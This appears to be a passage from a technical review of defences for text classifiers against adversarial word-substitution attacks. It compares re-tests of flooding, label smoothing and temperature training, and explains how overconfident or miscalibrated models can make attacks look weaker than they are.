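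Without any defence, the models scored 7.0% on SST-2 and 12.6% on AG News. Of the 872 SST-2 texts, adding flooding to FreeLB protected 26 more, while adding it to TAVAT protected 29 fewer. The choice of test texts alone could just about produce differences of this size, and Zhu and Rao trained each model only once. On AG News, the differences with FreeLB and InfoBERT are too small to count as gains. The evidence for a loss with TAVAT is slightly stronger because the loss appears on both datasets.

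Zhu and Rao had no firm explanation for the TAVAT result. They suggested that resistance to PGD and resistance to text attacks are partly separate. This is plausible because PGD can move word vectors to points that don't correspond to any real word. The flood level may also have been wrong for TAVAT, since they had varied it only with FreeLB. TAVAT without flooding remained their most robust model on SST-2.

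### A benchmark with four encoders

Wang and Lin published a broader re-test in January 2025. They used four encoder models: BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a newer model designed to produce text embeddings. Their four main datasets were SST-2, MR, MRPC and SciTail. In SciTail, the model decides whether one science sentence implies another. They attacked every text in each test set, whereas many earlier studies had used samples of up to 1,000.

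They fine-tuned each model for four epochs and chose the learning rate by accuracy on held-out data. For both versions of label smoothing, they tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5. They describe the settings of the other defences but give no flood level for Flooding-X. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was as follows:

| Defence | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
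| PGD | 8.7 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| FreeLB | 8.6 | 6.4 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| TAVAT | 10.7 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 6.7 |
| Flooding-X | 11.6 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| Label smoothing | 12.3 | 11.6 | 22.2 | 12.7 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.5 | 23.5 | 15.8 | 13.0 |

Flooding-X beat all three forms of adversarial training on BERT but made the other three encoders slightly easier to attack. Both versions of label smoothing beat every other method in the table on all four encoders. (Two temperature-based defences in the same benchmark scored far higher.)

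The other datasets show how far this pattern holds. Averaged over the four encoders, accuracy under TextFooler was:

| Defence | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 44.8 |
| PGD | 8.2 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 46.6 |
| FreeLB | 7.9 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 47.2 |
| TAVAT | 9.4 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 49.9 |
| Flooding-X | 7.2 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 47.0 |
| Label smoothing | 14.7 | 16.3 | 7.4 | 47.6 |
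| Adversarial label smoothing | 16.9 | 14.5 | 7.8 | 48.4 |

On SST-2 and MR, two sets of short film reviews, label smoothing roughly doubled accuracy under attack. On the two sentence-pair tasks, its advantage over adversarial training disappeared. The sentence-pair result fits the earlier work of Yang, Roth and colleagues, who found almost no black-box gain on SNLI, another sentence-pair task, but they also found almost none on MR.

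The consistency of label smoothing is more convincing than the size of any one gain. Each version of it raised accuracy above the undefended model's in all 32 comparisons, across four datasets, four encoders and two attacks (TextFooler and TextBugger). Flooding-X raised accuracy in 17 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and left it unchanged in one, but it helped in all eight comparisons with BERT. Wang and Lin's statement that Flooding-X consistently underperforms is fair as a comparison with most other defences, but it does not reflect this difference between encoders.

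Which version of smoothing did better depended on the encoder. On SST-2, adversarial smoothing was 12 points ahead of ordinary smoothing with RoBERTa but 6 points behind with DeBERTa. Over the eight combinations of encoder and film-review dataset, the two versions averaged 15.7% and 15.5%. With two classes, adversarial smoothing has the same optimum as ordinary smoothing at twice the α, so there is little reason to expect a large, consistent difference between them.

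Wang and Lin suggest that flooding fails because it keeps the loss above a threshold, which stops the model from learning fine decision boundaries, and because it treats all examples alike. Neither reason distinguishes flooding from label smoothing, which also prevents a near-zero loss and uses the same α for every example. The clean accuracies also fit this explanation poorly. RoBERTa reached 95.0% on SST-2 with Flooding-X and 93.8% without it, so the model trained with Flooding-X had evidently learned the task.

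A better candidate explanation is that label smoothing sets a target for each training text, while flooding sets one only for the average loss of a batch. A flooded model may therefore be as confident as an ordinary one on most of the individual texts an attacker picks. Wang and Lin did not measure confidence on individual texts, so this remains a conjecture.

They also tested RoBERTa on two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions. On SIQA, which concerns social situations, the undefended model and Flooding-X both scored 58.0% under TextFooler, both versions of smoothing scored 59.8%, and TAVAT scored 62.3%. On CSQA, none of these methods changed accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

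### A second test from the same group

*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, published in July 2025, shares two authors with the benchmark, so it is not a fully separate replication. It proposes a different defence and includes Flooding-X and adversarial label smoothing for comparison. The new datasets were CR, a set of customer reviews; SUBJ, in which the model separates subjective from objective sentences; and SICK, another sentence-pair task. For BERT under TextFooler, the results were:

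| Dataset | None | Best of PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT | Flooding-X | Adversarial label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 4.1 | 18.1 |
| MR | 5.4 | 11.8 | 3.5 | 15.4 |
| CR | 4.0 | 15.2 | 3.2 | 10.1 |
| SUBJ | 25.3 | 50.3 | 24.2 | 38.6 |
| MRPC | 2.3 | 11.5 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| SICK | 20.8 | 37.2 | 24.8 | 29.2 |

Adversarial label smoothing again helped on every dataset and again did best on film reviews. Adversarial training was clearly ahead on the other four datasets. Flooding-X did slightly worse than the undefended model on all four single-sentence datasets and better on the two sentence-pair datasets.

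The researchers also trained models on one review dataset and attacked them on another. Under TextFooler, adversarial label smoothing did better than no defence in three of four tests, but by no more than 2.4 points. In the fourth, where the model was trained on MR and attacked on SST-2, it reduced accuracy from 10.6% to 8.8%. Flooding-X did worse than no defence in three of the four tests. Yang, Roth and colleagues had also found that smoothing loses most of its benefit on unfamiliar text.

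This group has also come closest to testing generative language models. In January, Wang and Lin left them out because prompted models were less accurate on clean text. Llama3-8B, given instructions but no examples, scored 76.9% on MRPC, compared with 84.4% for fine-tuned BERT. That reason does not apply to generative models fine-tuned as classifiers. The July study included three of these, two from the OPT family and one from Qwen2.5, all with fewer than 500 million parameters. On SST-2, the Qwen model's accuracy was 93.5% on clean text but only 5.7% under TextFooler, which made it about as fragile as BERT. The OPT models were slightly more fragile. The only defence tried on these models was the study's own, so it is still unknown whether flooding or smoothing would protect a generative model used in this way.

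### Flooding against a white-box attack

The best later result for flooding comes from Yang, Liu and He (2024). They tested Flooding-X as a rival to their own method, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT), against GBDA, a white-box attack that uses gradients to search for a probability distribution over substitute words. Accuracy under attack for BERT, on 800 texts per dataset, was:

| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Flooding-X | FAT |
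|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.4 | 40.0 | 46.8 |
| AG News | 0.4 | 16.3 | 26.5 |
| QNLI | 16.3 | 47.8 | 42.3 |

The GBDA figures appear to come from the paper's own runs. In its comparison under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, every Flooding-X figure is marked as copied from Liu and colleagues, who tested those three attacks, but the GBDA figures have no such mark. The GBDA table therefore counts as new evidence, while the familiar 40.5% on IMDB under TextFooler does not, because it is one of the copied figures.

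The gains are too large to be chance, but GBDA relies on gradients and may fail because they have become less useful. Yang, Liu and He used the original GBDA implementation and do not describe any adjustment for flooding. On AG News, GBDA reduced Flooding-X's accuracy to 16.3%, far below the 42.4% that Liu and colleagues reported under TextFooler. This is expected, because TextFooler is a black-box attack and has no access to the model's gradients. On QNLI the order reverses, with accuracy of 47.8% under GBDA and 27.9% under TextFooler. Gradient masking could explain the reversal, but GBDA was also the weaker attack on ordinary BERT there, so it may be poorly suited to the dataset.

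The same study weakens the original comparison between flooding and adversarial training. Yang, Liu and He ran FAT, which takes one attack step per update, for 30 epochs. This requires about as many passes through the network as the ten epochs of five-step PGD in the Flooding-X experiments. Under TextFooler, FAT reached 70.8% on IMDB, 62.3% on AG News and 48.3% on QNLI, each about 20 to 30 points above Flooding-X. Adversarial training on word vectors can evidently do much better than it did in Liu and colleagues' baselines, if it runs for enough epochs.

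### Why the results conflict

On SST-2, four studies have tested BERT with flooding on all the training texts and attacked it with TextFooler:

| Study | Training texts | Epochs | Flood level | No defence | Flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | about 67,000 | 10 | by gradient accordance | 10.8 | 34.9 |
| Zhu and Rao | about 61,000 | not stated | 0.0125 to 0.05 | 7.0 | 4.1 to 7.5 |
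| Wang and Lin | 6,920 | 4 | not stated | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* | 6,920 | 4 | not stated | 6.3 | 4.1 |

Training length probably explains much of the gap between Liu and colleagues' results and those of the 2025 benchmark. In the original experiments, Flooding-X after five epochs was only about as robust as ordinary BERT after ten, which puts it near 11%, and its robustness began to rise steeply at epoch 7. Wang and Lin stopped at epoch 4 and got 11.6%, close to what the original curve would predict.

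The number of updates differs even more than the number of epochs. With batches of 32, ten epochs on 67,000 texts take about 21,000 updates, while four epochs on 6,920 texts take fewer than 900. Since flooding takes effect only late in training, a short run may end soon after the effect begins. Short training also seems to make adversarial training less effective. TAVAT's gain over ordinary BERT was 8.8 points in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 4.1 in the benchmark.

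This explanation is less certain for the other two studies. Zhu and Rao do not give the number of epochs for their flooding-only models, although most of their other runs lasted ten or more. The July 2025 study reports four epochs of fine-tuning, but also that each baseline used its original paper's default settings, which would mean ten epochs for Flooding-X. If either study used ten epochs, something else must explain its result.

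A small training set cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhu and Rao used almost as many texts as Liu and colleagues and still found no benefit. Liu and colleagues also believed that flooding works better on small datasets, which contradicts this explanation. Dataset size more plausibly matters because it affects the number of updates and the choice of $b$. Gradient accordance bases $b$ on the loss at which a particular run begins to overfit, so a value that works for 67,000 texts may not work for 6,920.

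Two of the three re-tests do not report the flood level, $b$, so their choice is hard to assess. Liu and colleagues found robustness very sensitive to $b$, so a poor choice could easily remove the benefit. Zhu and Rao report their levels, and their results count against flooding alone at $b = 0.05$ or below. They did not test flooding alone at higher levels, including 0.1 and 0.2, which worked best when they combined it with adversarial training.

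The choice of checkpoint could also affect the results. Liu and colleagues attacked the model from the last epoch. Wang and Lin selected the learning rate by clean accuracy, and Zhu and Rao set aside 10% of their training texts for validation. If clean accuracy levels off before robustness improves, selecting by clean accuracy can favour a model that flooding has hardly changed. None of the re-tests checked for this by attacking the same flooded model at several epochs.

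Reported results for undefended models differ enough to distort comparisons across studies. On SST-2, published accuracy for ordinary BERT under TextFooler ranges from 3.3% to 10.8%. The gap is wider on MR, where *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports 13.8% under TextFooler and 5.8% under TextBugger, while Wang and Lin report 3.9% and 22.8%. The models have almost the same clean accuracy, but TextBugger is the stronger attack in *SemRoDe* and TextFooler is stronger in Wang and Lin's results. The most likely cause is a difference in attack settings, such as the number of substitutes and the required similarity in meaning.

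Each study attacked its defended and undefended models in the same way, so these baseline differences do not explain why flooding gained 24 points in one study and nothing in another. The attack in the benchmark was also weak enough for a defence to show a gain, since adversarial label smoothing reached 23.5% with RoBERTa under that attack, compared with 5.4% for Flooding-X.

Results also disagree because training runs vary, and flooding is especially prone to this variation. The two 2025 studies share authors, a model, a dataset and an attack, yet their Flooding-X results on SST-2 are 11.6% and 4.1%. On MRPC they report identical figures for the undefended model, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, evidently from the same runs, while Flooding-X drops from 7.5% to 5.0%. These differences are larger than many of the effects the studies report, but much smaller than the original 24-point gain, which is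 therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Length of training is the best explanation, but nobody has tested it directly. Testing it would require training BERT for ten epochs on the full SST-2 training set, with flood levels from 0.01 to at least 0.2 and several random seeds, and attacking each model after every epoch.

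## Attacks that correct for the model's confidence

The attacks described so far used the model's unadjusted probabilities, so gradient masking can make them fail. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) deliberately built models with misleading probabilities and showed that an attacker can undo the effect by rescaling the logits before searching. They did not test flooding or label smoothing, and no later study seems to have tested either this way, so the implications for both methods have to be inferred from the mechanism.

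### How an attack loses its signal

A temperature $T$ divides the logits before softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 raises the model's confidence, and one above 1 lowers it. Neither changes its predictions, so the same edits still fool it, but the attacker may no longer be able to find them. Raina and colleagues argue that when confidence is close to 100%, or close to an even split between the classes, it is nearly the same for every input, so the attacker can't tell which edits are useful.

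Suppose a two-class model has a logit gap of 8 on some review, and deleting one of three words reduces the gap to 7.8, 6 or 3.5 (all invented):

| Gap after deletion | Ordinary logits | Logits × 10 | Logits ÷ 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | 0.9996 | 1 | 0.50000195 |
| 6.0 | 0.9975 | 1 | 0.50000150 |
| 3.5 | 0.9707 | 1 | 0.50000088 |

The ordinary probabilities show an attacker that the last word matters most. With logits ten times as large, all three probabilities round to 1, because in single precision, a common number format for these models, any gap between logits above about 17 gives a probability of exactly 1. The attacker then cannot rank the words. With logits a million times smaller, the probabilities look useless to a person, but a program can still rank the words correctly from the seventh decimal place.

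On a two-class task, a smaller logit gap always means a lower probability for the true class, whatever the temperature. TextFooler compares deletions and substitutes only by which lowers that probability most. Rescaling the logits on such a task should therefore affect TextFooler only through rounding.

### The demonstration on Rotten Tomatoes

Raina and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, the set of film-review sentences that other papers call MR, with three random seeds. They then made an overconfident version with a very low temperature and an underconfident version with a very high one. All versions have 89.0% clean accuracy. Besides BAE and TextFooler, the attacks were PWWS, another synonym-substitution attack, and DeepWordBug, which misspells words. Accuracy under attack, in percent, was:

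| Version | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Overconfident | 37.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Overconfident, recalibrated | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Underconfident | 31.2 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
| Underconfident, recalibrated | 31.5 | 21.9 | 27.6 | 31.5 |
| Underconfident, temperature found by search | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.9 | 22.0 |

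The overconfident version looks three times as robust to TextFooler as the original, although both models predict the same label for every text. The gain disappears once the evaluator recalibrates the overconfident model.

To see what had gone wrong in the search, Raina and colleagues compared how an attack ranked the words of each review for the original model and the overconfident one. The average rank correlation was only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 would mean the same order. They describe the attacker's signal as noisy. For TextFooler on a two-class task, rounding is probably the main cause of the low correlation, because in exact arithmetic the correlation would be 1. This fits the results under TextFooler, where both corrected versions return to the same 17.82% as the original model.

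The underconfident version gained only 3 points under TextFooler, even though its average confidence was 50.00007%. Single precision has about a dozen steps between that average and an even split, which is coarse but still enough to rank many of the edits. The version gained 12 points under DeepWordBug.

This asymmetry matters for label smoothing, which also lowers confidence, but by far less. With two classes and α = 0.45, the target confidence is 77.5%.

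The effect is not small on every dataset, however. On AG News, which has four classes, the underconfident version raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 59.2%, and the overconfident version raised it to 84.8%. On a set of Twitter messages sorted into six emotions, the underconfident version raised accuracy only from 5.8% to 6.8%.

### Overconfidence by accident

Raina and colleagues found that ordinary-looking training code can unintentionally have the same effect as a temperature chosen to confuse researchers. They were testing DDi-AT, a recent form of adversarial training that had shown promise on images, and it produced models that were almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction. They traced this to gradient normalisation, which divides each gradient by its length. This probably stops updates from shrinking as the loss approaches zero, so training keeps driving the logits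 apart.

Adding the same step to other training methods gave these results under TextFooler:

| Training of DeBERTa | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| PGD | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 58.0 | 17.7 |
| DDi-AT | 56.5 | 18.4 |

A researcher who compared normalised PGD with ordinary training would have reported an entirely spurious gain of 40 points, but standard PGD kept its gain of about 2 points.

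### Recalibration as an evaluation check

The check works on any classifier whose logits the evaluator can read:

1. Run the trained model on a labelled validation set and record the logits.
2. Find the temperature that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on that set. This is a search over a single number, and it leaves the model's parameters alone.
3. Attack the model with its logits divided by that temperature.
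4. Give the altered texts to the original model and count how many it still classifies correctly.

The last step is a fair test of the defence because the attacker rescales only a private copy of the model and leaves the deployed model unchanged. Rescaling does not change any predictions, so the deployed model also misclassifies any text that the copy misclassifies.

Step 2 can fail. The underconfident DeBERTa needed a temperature of roughly a millionth, but the optimiser did not get close to that value, and average confidence was still 50.00004% afterwards. Raina and colleagues therefore also searched for the most damaging temperature by running DeepWordBug on the validation set at different temperatures and keeping the one that gave the lowest accuracy. This recovered the original figures almost completely, but it requires repeating the attack many times. They recommend the simpler method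 as a minimum for every robustness evaluation. That method should work on a smoothed model, which needs a far less extreme temperature.

Recalibration also requires logits, or probabilities precise enough to recover the gap between them. With two classes, an attacker who sees a probability of 0.775 can compute this gap as $\ln(0.775/0.225) \approx 1.24$, but one who sees 1.0000 learns only that the gap is large. Extreme overconfidence can therefore hinder attacks on a commercial service that publishes rounded probabilities, even though the adversarial examples still exist and a better search could find them. Flooding and label smoothing make this problem less likely to be hidden, since both discourage near-certain predictions.

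One shortcut is to test the defended model on texts that fool an ordinary model. When Raina and colleagues did this with DDi-AT, its accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 18.4% after recalibration. High accuracy on these texts is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, although low accuracy is good evidence that it doesn't.

### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also proposed a defence of their own, which is to apply the temperature during training and remove it afterwards. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy computed from $z/T$, so its derivative with respect to the true class's logit is

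$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = \frac{p_y(T) - 1}{T},$$

where $p_y(T)$ is the true class's probability at temperature $T$. With $T = 200$, a logit gap of 8 counts as a gap of 0.04 and a probability of 51%. The model has hardly begun to satisfy the loss on an example that ordinary training would treat as finished, so training keeps pushing that example's logits apart. Label smoothing does the reverse and pulls them together once the gap passes its target.

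The proposed explanation is that wider logit gaps are harder for an attacker to close. That can't be sufficient, because multiplying all the logits by 200 widens every gap without moving any decision boundary. Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to future work, but they recalibrated before measuring, so their gains do not come from the scale of the logits.

On Rotten Tomatoes, training at $T = 200$ raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%. The gain was smaller under BAE (32.4% to 35.8%) and larger under DeepWordBug (21.1% to 35.2%). The defended model's accuracy under TextFooler had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over three seeds, so the size of that improvement is uncertain. Without recalibration, the same model scored 56.6% under TextFooler, so about four fifths of its apparent advantage over the ordinary model disappeared with recalibration.

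The benefit varied across datasets. This table gives the temperature that worked best under TextFooler, with all figures after recalibration:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best high temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 18.8 | 26.8 (T = 200) |
| Twitter emotions | 6.5 | 11.8 (T = 200) |
| MRPC | 38.8 | 43.9 (T = 10) |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 5.4 | 9.2 (T = 10) |
| QNLI | 20.7 | 23.5 (T = 50) |
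| AG News | 29.5 | 29.1 (T = 1.5) |

Picking the best of several temperatures makes the method look slightly better than it is. On MRPC, $T = 50$ reduced accuracy to 31.9%. The gain on the Twitter data came with a 7-point drop in clean accuracy. On AG News, every temperature tried on the full training set made the model easier to attack, and $T = 20$ lowered accuracy to 23.5%. With only 10,000 training texts, the same temperature raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%, a difference that Raina and colleagues could not explain.

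### The benchmark's much larger figures

Wang and Lin included high-temperature training in their 2025 benchmark under the name TTSO, with $T = 10$. The method raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler from 6.6% to 41.6%, far above the accuracy with label smoothing or any other established defence.

They describe no recalibration before the attacks. This matters because a model trained at $T = 10$ and run at $T = 1$ is just the kind that needs it. If training brings the scaled gap to 4, the raw gap is 40, and the probability rounds to exactly 1. The film-review dataset that both studies used makes the discrepancy plain. Under TextFooler, the results for ordinary training and for $T = 10$ were:

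| Model | Raina and colleagues, recalibrated | Wang and Lin |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.0 → 25.9 | 3.9 → 35.3 |
| RoBERTa | 17.0 → 22.0 | 6.8 → 42.4 |
| DeBERTa | 18.8 → 23.2 | 9.9 → 47.8 |

The gains in the benchmark are six to nine times as large. Both teams used the default settings of the same attack library, but the comparison is loose because their ordinary models already differ a good deal. Still, a gap of this size and direction is what one would expect if only one team corrected for confidence.

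The query counts are also consistent with this. On SST-2, TextBugger averaged 41 queries per text against ordinary BERT, 45 against the model with label smoothing and 96 against TTSO. The accuracies of the last two, 39.2% and 50.9%, seem too close to explain twice as many queries. A possible reason is that an attacker who sees only ties keeps none of the edits. The text then stays close to the original, so more of the later candidates pass the attack's similarity limit and reach the model.

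Wang and Lin say temperature training produced this result by correcting the model's miscalibration and softening its predictions. If they ran the trained models at $T = 1$, the method instead worsened the miscalibration and sharpened the predictions. If four fifths of the gain on SST-2 with BERT is illusory, as it was for DeBERTa at $T = 200$, TTSO's accuracy would be about 14%, in the same range as label smoothing. This estimate is rough, but it is reason enough not to conclude from the benchmark that high-temperature training is the better defence.

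The benchmark also introduces a variant, TTSO++, which sets the temperature separately for each example:

$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the prediction. With two classes the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. Wang and Lin attribute the variant's slightly better results, such as 43.3% instead of 41.6% on SST-2 with BERT, to adapting the temperature to each example. An adjustment of at most 3.5% seems too small to explain the improvement, and differences between training runs could easily account for gains of this size. Wang and Lin also describe the method inconsistently, writing in one passage that uncertain predictions receive a lower temperature and in another that they receive a higher one. The formula gives them a higher one.

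### The same mistake with images

Researchers had met the same problem in image classifiers several years earlier. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation. They trained a classifier at a high temperature, trained a second one on its softened outputs, and ran the second at temperature 1. The second classifier's logits were so far apart that the gradients nearly vanished, and the attacks of the time mostly failed. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence within a year, in part by dividing the logits by the training temperature again. Raina and colleagues apply much the same correction to text.

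Mosbach and colleagues similarly reported in 2018 that logit squeezing, a penalty that keeps the logits small, made adversarial images harder to find without making the classifier robust. In tests on MNIST the following year, Shafahi and colleagues also found no gain from label smoothing alone.

The most direct precedent is the study of label smoothing by Fu and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier's accuracy under a PGD attack was 0%. Smoothing with α = 0.9 raised it to about 75%, well above two classifiers that had gone through adversarial training. Then they tried other attacks:

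| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training (two models) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8 | 51.2 and 55.1 |
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 6.9 | 49.4 and 53.2 |
| PGD with 20 varied starting points | 0.15 | 49.1 and 52.7 |
| PGD images made for an ordinary model | 8.2 | 85.2 and 88.6 |

In the last row, images made without any access to the smoothed model fooled it more than 90% of the time, which is especially strong evidence against smoothing as a defence. Fu and colleagues concluded that smoothing had misdirected the attack's search without eliminating the adversarial images. The adversarially trained models lost only a few points to the stronger attacks.

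A wider search, with more starting points and larger steps, exposed the smoothed model's weakness. Changing the temperature would not have, because PGD on images uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The model still scored 74.1% when the attack minimised the logit gap directly, and dividing all logits by a positive number leaves the signs of that gap's gradient unchanged.

Smoothing can also make adversarial training look more effective than it is. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) combined smoothing with one-step adversarial training, and the resulting image classifier looked robust largely because of gradient masking.

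### What follows for flooding and label smoothing

On two-class tasks, the illusion that Raina and colleagues describe is unlikely to explain either method's gains against TextFooler. Rescaling the logits changes TextFooler's choices on these tasks only through rounding, which matters only when the model is extremely confident. A smoothed model with a logit gap of about 1.24 is far less confident than that, and flooding also discourages extreme confidence. Recalibration would therefore probably not remove the gain that Yang and colleagues found for label smoothing on SST-2. The same reasoning applies to four of the five datasets in the Flooding-X experiments, all but AG News.

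With more classes, scale can mislead the attacker without any rounding. Suppose a four-class model gives the true class a lead over each of the others, and two candidate edits leave these gaps:

| Edit | Gaps to the other classes | Probability of true class | With logits ÷ 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| B | 3, 3, 3 | 0.87 | 0.39 |

Edit A has nearly flipped the label, and an attacker using the ordinary probabilities keeps it. Dividing the logits by 4.5 reduces a gap of 8 to about the 1.77 that label smoothing targets at α = 0.45. Edit B then gives the correct label the lower probability, so the attacker keeps edit B, even though it is further from flipping the label. Real smoothing changes more than the scale of the logits, so the example shows only that the mechanism is possible at a realistic strength. But recalibration is most needed on AG News for both methods,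 because artificially lowering confidence raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 28 points there and label smoothing helped BERT most consistently on the same dataset.

This correction is also needed for SemAttack, whose search depends on the scale of the logits even with two classes. Label smoothing's unusually large gains against this white-box attack suggest masking but do not prove it, because SemAttack and TextFooler draw their substitutes from different pools. An evaluator could divide the smoothed model's logits by about 0.15, which would widen a gap of 1.24 back to about 8, and run the attack again. If the gain disappeared, the scale of the logits was the cause.

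A defence could pass all these checks and still have undetected weaknesses. Smoothing pulls the logits of training examples towards a fixed target, and the logits might stay near that target under most single-word edits, then fall steeply once the right two or three words change together. A greedy search that tests one word at a time would then get little guidance, and changing the temperature would not help. Results from Fu and colleagues suggest that smoothed image classifiers have a problem of this kind, although the smoothing strength in that work, α = 0.9, was twice that common for text.

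Detecting a plateau takes a larger search. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives an example from text retrieval, using an attack that keeps several partly edited texts as candidates at once. Adversarial training seemed to reduce the attack's success a great deal when the attack kept 8 texts and ran for at most 128 steps, but the reduction was much smaller with 16 texts and up to 512 steps. The main tests of flooding and label smoothing relied on TextFooler and similar greedy attacks, which follow a single text and don't undo edits.

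## Whether softened predictions are better calibrated

Label smoothing makes a BERT classifier less confident, even on adversarial texts that it misclassifies, but its confidence does not necessarily become more accurate. On ordinary test text, smoothing has mostly worsened the calibration of BERT-type models. In a test on toxic comments, it also made confidence less reliable for identifying which texts an attacker had altered.

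It is easy to confuse lower confidence, better calibration and the ability to spot attacks. Suppose two models each classify 95% of clean texts correctly and get every attacked text wrong (all figures invented):

| Average confidence | Clean texts | Attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 97% | 80% |
| Softened model | 75% | 65% |

The softened model is less confident on both clean and attacked texts. On clean texts its confidence is 20 points too low, while the ordinary model's is only 2 points too high. The difference between clean and attacked texts is also smaller for the softened model, at 10 points rather than 17.

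### Confidence on texts that fooled the model

Yang and colleagues recorded BERT's average confidence in its wrong answers after successful attacks. Under TextFooler, smoothing at α = 0.45 lowered it from 78.4% to 63.6% on SST-2 and from 59.0% to 42.5% on AG News. They concluded that smoothing reduces overconfident errors.

Smoothing at this strength lowers confidence in correct answers too. The target for the true class is 77.5% with two classes, 70% with three and 66.3% with four, while an ordinary model's confidence can approach 100%. The predicted class must have at least 50% with two classes and 25% with four, so each model's confidence can be compared with the range available to it. On SST-2, the ordinary model's confidence of 78.4% is 57% of the way from 50% to 100%, and the smoothed model's 63.6% is about halfway from 50% to 77.5%.

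| BERT under TextFooler | Ordinary | Smoothed | Position in range, ordinary | Position in range, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.4 | 63.6 | 57% | 50% |
| MR | 67.9 | 58.3 | 36% | 30% |
| Yelp | 64.9 | 55.4 | 30% | 19% |
| AG News | 59.0 | 42.5 | 45% | 42% |
| SNLI | 68.3 | 52.6 | 52% | 53% |

The lower ceiling accounts for most of the fall in confidence, including about 13 of the 15 points on SST-2 and all of the fall on SNLI. Adversarial label smoothing is an exception. Its target is 55%, but its average confidence on AG News is 32.9%, only 26% of the way from the 25% minimum to that target.

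This comparison assumes that the smoothed model's confidence on clean text reaches its target and that probabilities, not logits, are the right scale. The second assumption matters a great deal, because on the logit scale the smoothed model is relatively more confident in its mistakes. The two SST-2 averages correspond to logit gaps of about 1.29 for the ordinary model and 0.56 for the smoothed one. The smoothed model's gap is 45% of its target gap of 1.24, while the ordinary model's is only 16% of a gap of 8, which it might have on a clean review.

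The averages also cover different texts, since each includes only successful attacks. This matters most for SemAttack, which fooled the ordinary SST-2 model far more often than the smoothed one. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so the model's confidence in the wrong label mainly reflects how far the last word swap moved the text past the decision boundary. An attacker could obtain higher confidence in a wrong answer.

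Robustness also does not improve in proportion to the drop in confidence. On AG News, label smoothing with α = 0.1 gave almost the full reduction in TextFooler's success rate, but it lowered average confidence in the wrong answers only to 55.2%, a drop less than a quarter as large as at α = 0.45.

### Calibration on ordinary text

Yang and colleagues describe label smoothing as a "robustness and calibration tool" but report no calibration error. Their accuracy figures suggest that the error was large and that the smoothed model was badly underconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) is at least the difference between overall accuracy and average confidence. Smoothed BERT classified 92.1% of clean SST-2 texts correctly, so if its average confidence was no higher than the 77.5% target, its ECE was at least 14.6 points. The same calculation for AG News gives at least 28 points.

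Much weaker smoothing also worsened calibration when Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, measured it directly. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks with a target of 90% for the true class, then tested each model on the dataset it was trained on and on a less familiar one. The tasks were inference between sentences (SNLI, then MNLI), spotting paraphrases (QQP, then Twitter posts) and choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence (SWAG, then the harder HellaSWAG). The ECE, in percentage points and averaged over five training runs, was:

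| Ordinary → smoothed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.5 → 7.1 | 1.9 → 6.4 |
| QQP | 2.7 → 6.3 | 2.3 → 6.1 |
| SWAG | 2.5 → 10.0 | 1.8 → 8.8 |
| MNLI (unfamiliar) | 7.0 → 3.7 | 3.6 → 4.5 |
| Twitter (unfamiliar) | 8.5 → 6.3 | 9.6 → 8.9 |
| HellaSWAG (unfamiliar) | 12.6 → 5.7 | 11.9 → 2.1 |

Label smoothing raised calibration error on all three familiar datasets and lowered it in five of the six tests on unfamiliar ones, probably because it lowers confidence whether or not that confidence was too high. The ordinary models were already well calibrated on familiar text, so there was little overconfidence to remove. They were much more overconfident on HellaSWAG, where accuracy was only 34% for BERT and 42% for RoBERTa.

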